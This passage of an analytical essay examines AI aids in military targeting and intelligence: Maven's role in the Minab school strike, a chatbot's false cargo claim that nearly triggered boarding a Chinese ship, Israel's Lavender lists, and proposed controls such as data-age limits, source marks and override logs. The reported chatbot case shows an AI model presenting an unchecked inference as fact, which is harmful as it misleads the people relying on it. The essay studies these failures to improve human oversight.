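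Maven's role is less certain. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day. Maven had cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. The sources had taken part in the military's internal review, so they were well placed to know, but outsiders cannot check their account.

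Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the programme behind such teams. The Pentagon launched it in 2022 to map where civilians were before an attack, and the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. That judgement covers many operations and cannot show that a specialist would have looked at this building, although checking for civilians near a planned target was the team's job.

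Investigators delivered their findings on the Iran school strike to Central Command in April. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that members of Congress called on the Pentagon in July to publish the findings, but it had still not done so by 23 October. Associated Press (2026) blames the gaps in the public account on the Pentagon's silence and on the Iranian government's political use of the attack.

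### Who decided, and what went wrong

David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. This was his opinion, but it agrees with Bloomberg's description of Maven as informing a human decision. Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that such assurances miss the point because the danger comes from people making deadly decisions with AI's help. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

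Petraeus and Keating can both be right. An officer who saw only a record labelling the building a Revolutionary Guard facility had the authority to refuse the strike but no obvious reason to. But if CNN's sources are right, senior commanders knew that some records were out of date, and their decision to go ahead was part of the failure. On the legal question, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

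Bad data is the best-supported explanation for the strike, and old records could have led to the same strike without any AI. Organisational pressure is the next best supported, since CNN's sources describe the rush for targets and Bloomberg's describe the missing specialists. Automation bias may have contributed, but the only evidence for it is one outlet's report of overconfident staff. Nothing in these accounts suggests automation surprise, since Maven's recommendation was what one would expect given the label in the records.

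Two steps in specifying the system could have exposed the problem. Tracing each item of data from its origin to the screen would probably have revealed that one tool's corrections never reached the target database. An interviewer could also have asked intelligence analysts what they do when they notice an incorrect record. Neither step would have dealt with commanders who bypassed a warning. The designers would have had to decide who may clear a warning and what that person must look at first to address this.

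### The false report about a Chinese ship

The US military came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026 because of a false intelligence report, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN article from September. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises how the error spread:

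1. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest and asked about it.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The resulting report described it as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.
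4. The report circulated within the military, which prepared to intercept the ship. Two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air.
5. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo.

This account comes entirely from four unnamed people. More than one of them described the preparations, but the remark that the report "almost started a war" is the opinion of one person, who also called the report "entirely false". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered its questions.

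Accounts of how the error came to light give little detail. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), credits officials who "dug deeper". It isn't clear why they did. If every boarding requires someone to reread the underlying intelligence, the military has a safeguard that worked, though very late, but if one person happened to be suspicious, a similar error might get through next time.

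Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias. That is probably true of the analyst, who seems to have passed on the chatbot's answer without checking it against the manifest. It fits the later readers less well, because they relied on what looked like a colleague's finished work and apparently did not know that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. Their mistake was more like that of the air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes, who trusted colleagues' reports.

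The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first. An experienced officer who recognizes a chatbot's answer on a screen might ask where it came from, but the standard format removed that cue. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources or to brief colleagues on the uncertainty. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

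Bad data is a less likely cause here than at Minab, since there is no report that the manifest was wrong. Wartime pressure may have discouraged questions, but no source reports that it did. Organisation did play a part, because AI use across the military is decentralised and CNN found no single standard for verifying what these tools produce.

This error could have been caught when the chatbot's purpose was decided. A specification could have allowed it to find and translate passages from a manifest but not to conclude what a cargo is for, which requires expert judgement. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, who made nearly the same distinction in November. He said automated target recognition had "really earned its place", while automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". Testers could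 also have given analysts a chatbot with a planted error about a cargo and tracked whether the error reached the finished report.

### Lavender

The dispute over Israel's Lavender system began in April 2024, when the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing six intelligence officers, reported that the army had used it early in the Gaza war to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that commanders let staff adopt its lists without examining the underlying data, and that some spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating repeats the outlet's claims that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that the system was wrong up to 10% of the time.

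The Israeli military rejected this description in a statement to the Guardian. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It added that its directives require analysts to independently examine each target to verify that an attack would be lawful.

Part of this disagreement is about wording, since software that cross-references sources and produces a score could fit both descriptions. The important dispute is whether anyone examined the targets independently. The military's account of its rules doesn't refute the officers' account of what they did, because busy staff can reduce a required examination to 20 seconds. But the accounts of six anonymous officers cannot establish how common the practice was. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name, and how often they rejected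 one, would do much to settle the dispute, but neither side has published any.

If the reported figures are right, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list, or 10%, were wrongly marked. Reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds per person, compared with nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. But the check was too narrow as well as too short. Confirming that a target is male can reveal that a woman is using the phone, but however long the check takes, it can't reveal that the man is a police officer or a relative with the same name.

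If commanders told staff to accept the lists, organisational pressure explains their acceptance better than automation bias does, because they were following orders rather than deferring to a machine. By +972's account, the army had sampled several hundred names and knew the error rate, so it was not a surprise. The time to prevent this was when designers divided the work between person and software. A designer who listed the ways a name could be wrong and checked which ones the reviewer could detect would have seen that the human step did almost nothing.

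### Claims of benefit

In May 2026, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the war with Iran. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that drones and crewed aircraft needed warnings from Top Secret intelligence about Iranian threats. People took 20 to 30 minutes to get this information to a crew, but a small team using AI converted it to the lower Secret level and put it in cockpits within two to three seconds.

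The time saving is plausible and would matter, because an aircraft flying at 300 km/h covers 100 to 150 km in 20 to 30 minutes, far enough to enter a missile's range before the warning arrives. The number of aircraft saved is harder to assess. Conley said that the command had data indicating it but gave no figures in the testimony Seck reports. Iranian fire had brought down an F-15E and an A-10 by then, but a count of losses can't show how many more there would have been without the tool. Better evidence would be a list of times when a crew changed course after a warning and an Iranian missile battery was later confirmed in the area the crew had avoided.

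Conley's tool also does a safer job than target selection. It passes existing intelligence to someone who needs it, so a false warning usually leads to a detour. A missed warning leaves the crew no worse off than they would be without the tool, unless they have come to assume that no warning means no danger. The main new danger is to secrecy, because people now supervise the conversion instead of doing it, and a mistake could reveal an intelligence source to everyone cleared for Secret material.

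In August, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, made the broader claim that AI-enabled intelligence lets special operators carry out missions that would have been impossible years ago (Defense One, 2026). He is in a position to know, but he also leads the command whose analyst reportedly produced the false report about the ship. Neither Bradley's account nor Conley's includes the aids' mistakes. A fair assessment would compare the missions an aid made possible and the aircraft it saved with the errors it introduced over the same period.

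### Central Command's second check

After Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more publicly available information and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Pentagon officials say Maven does not select or remove targets by itself.

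This check, like an operator's, is independent only if it uses different evidence. If Maven uses the same old database entry, it will again identify the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, however good the model is. A recent image or a school's public web page is separate evidence. The same problem arose in 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Checking one database against another could only confirm the mistake because, as then CIA director George Tenet told Congress, several databases all still placed the embassy at its former address.

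Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 target records are wrong, and that a second check catches 90% of errors when separate evidence is available. With such evidence for every site, the check will miss two errors. If recent images or public information are available for only 12 of the 20 and the check relies on the old record for the other eight, it will miss about nine. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 correct records, analysts will see 49 false flags and about 11 true ones, and may start to dismiss all flags.

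The added public information therefore probably does more for independence than the added AI, but it can be faked. Bradley warned in the same August speech that hostile groups with simple AI tools are undermining confidence in digital information. An enemy could try to protect a base by creating a web page for a fictional school at the site. Analysts should treat such a page as a reason to look at the site again, not as proof that it is a school.

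Maven still cannot by itself correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases, so the next user will see the old label unless a person corrects it there. At Minab, according to CNN's sources, commanders bypassed existing warnings. More warnings will help only if somebody is required to act on them. The refreshed review procedures may require this, but their details are not public.

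### Running an aid in service

The table lists invented requirements for an aid that recommends fixed targets or drafts intelligence reports, with a way to check whether each is working.

| Control | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Data age | The aid shall show the date of the newest evidence of a site's present use. If that is over 90 days old, it shall hold back the target until a named officer has reviewed new evidence. | Put old entries into a test copy and count those that get through |
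| Visible sources | Every statement that AI wrote or inferred shall carry a mark and a link to its source, in the first report and in any that repeats it. | Trace ten circulated reports a week back to the original documents |
| Overrides | The system shall record who proceeded past a warning or rejected a recommendation, when and why. | Have someone outside the targeting cell read the reasons |
| Incident reports | Any user shall be able to report a mistake or near miss, and every unit with the aid shall receive a warning within 24 hours. | Measure the time from report to warning |
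| Pace | The aid shall release no more recommendations than the reviewers on duty can check. | Compare recorded review times with the time a proper check takes |

The date in the first row has to show when someone last assessed the target. A "last modified" date would make a ten-year-old assessment look fresh if a clerk had corrected the spelling of the site's name last week. Each kind of target also needs its own limit, because ninety days would be far too long for a mobile launcher, which can leave within minutes. Commanders will sometimes have good reason to act on old data, for example against an isolated radar that is transmitting. The requirement allows this after a review, but it makes one person responsible for each exception and prevents anyone from dismissing warnings in bulk.

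A source mark would have been an easy safeguard in the case of the Chinese ship. The report could have included the line "A chatbot inferred the cargo from the manifest; no analyst has confirmed it." The mark has to be copied along with the claim, because a second unit that repeats the claim without it could look like a second source.

If override records show that reviewers accepted 995 of 1,000 recommendations, the aid may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Supervisors can find out which by planting known errors, but only in a practice copy of the queue, because a missed error in the real queue could lead to a strike. The records should also cover rejections, since a reviewer who often rejects correct recommendations may need training, and a cluster of justified rejections may point to a fault in the data.

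Minab also shows how an inquiry can hinder learning. CNN's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, although the information might have helped commanders still launching strikes. They also said that the Pentagon had not ordered the usual third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that this was because the failures went back years and the case needed an independent inquiry, which was meant to replace that stage.

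That may justify keeping the question of blame separate, but it doesn't explain why other targeting staff couldn't receive a short warning to check old entries for buildings split off from military sites. Aviation handles this by separating safety reports from discipline. NASA collects confidential accounts from American pilots and controllers, removes their names and circulates the lessons. A military version would have to run on classified networks and accept reports of near misses like the one with the ship, which the public learned about only months later, from the press.

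Limits on pace are likely to meet the most resistance, because the buyers wanted speed. Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) contrasts two attitudes within the US military. A Pentagon official wanted tools that speed up strikes by identifying targets faster, while Special Operations Command officials described AI as a way to give troops more time. The same tool can serve either purpose, depending on how commanders use the time it saves.

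A real check may also take less time than its opponents fear. US forces reportedly struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. If checking one target against recent images takes ten minutes, 20 reviewers can check 120 an hour and finish all 1,000 in eight hours and 20 minutes. The full list of candidates was probably longer, and some sites would need more than ten minutes, but planners had prepared many of these targets before the war began. Where time is short, a commander can use the limit to work out how many targets the staff can check properly before the deadline, and the rest can wait for the next day's list.
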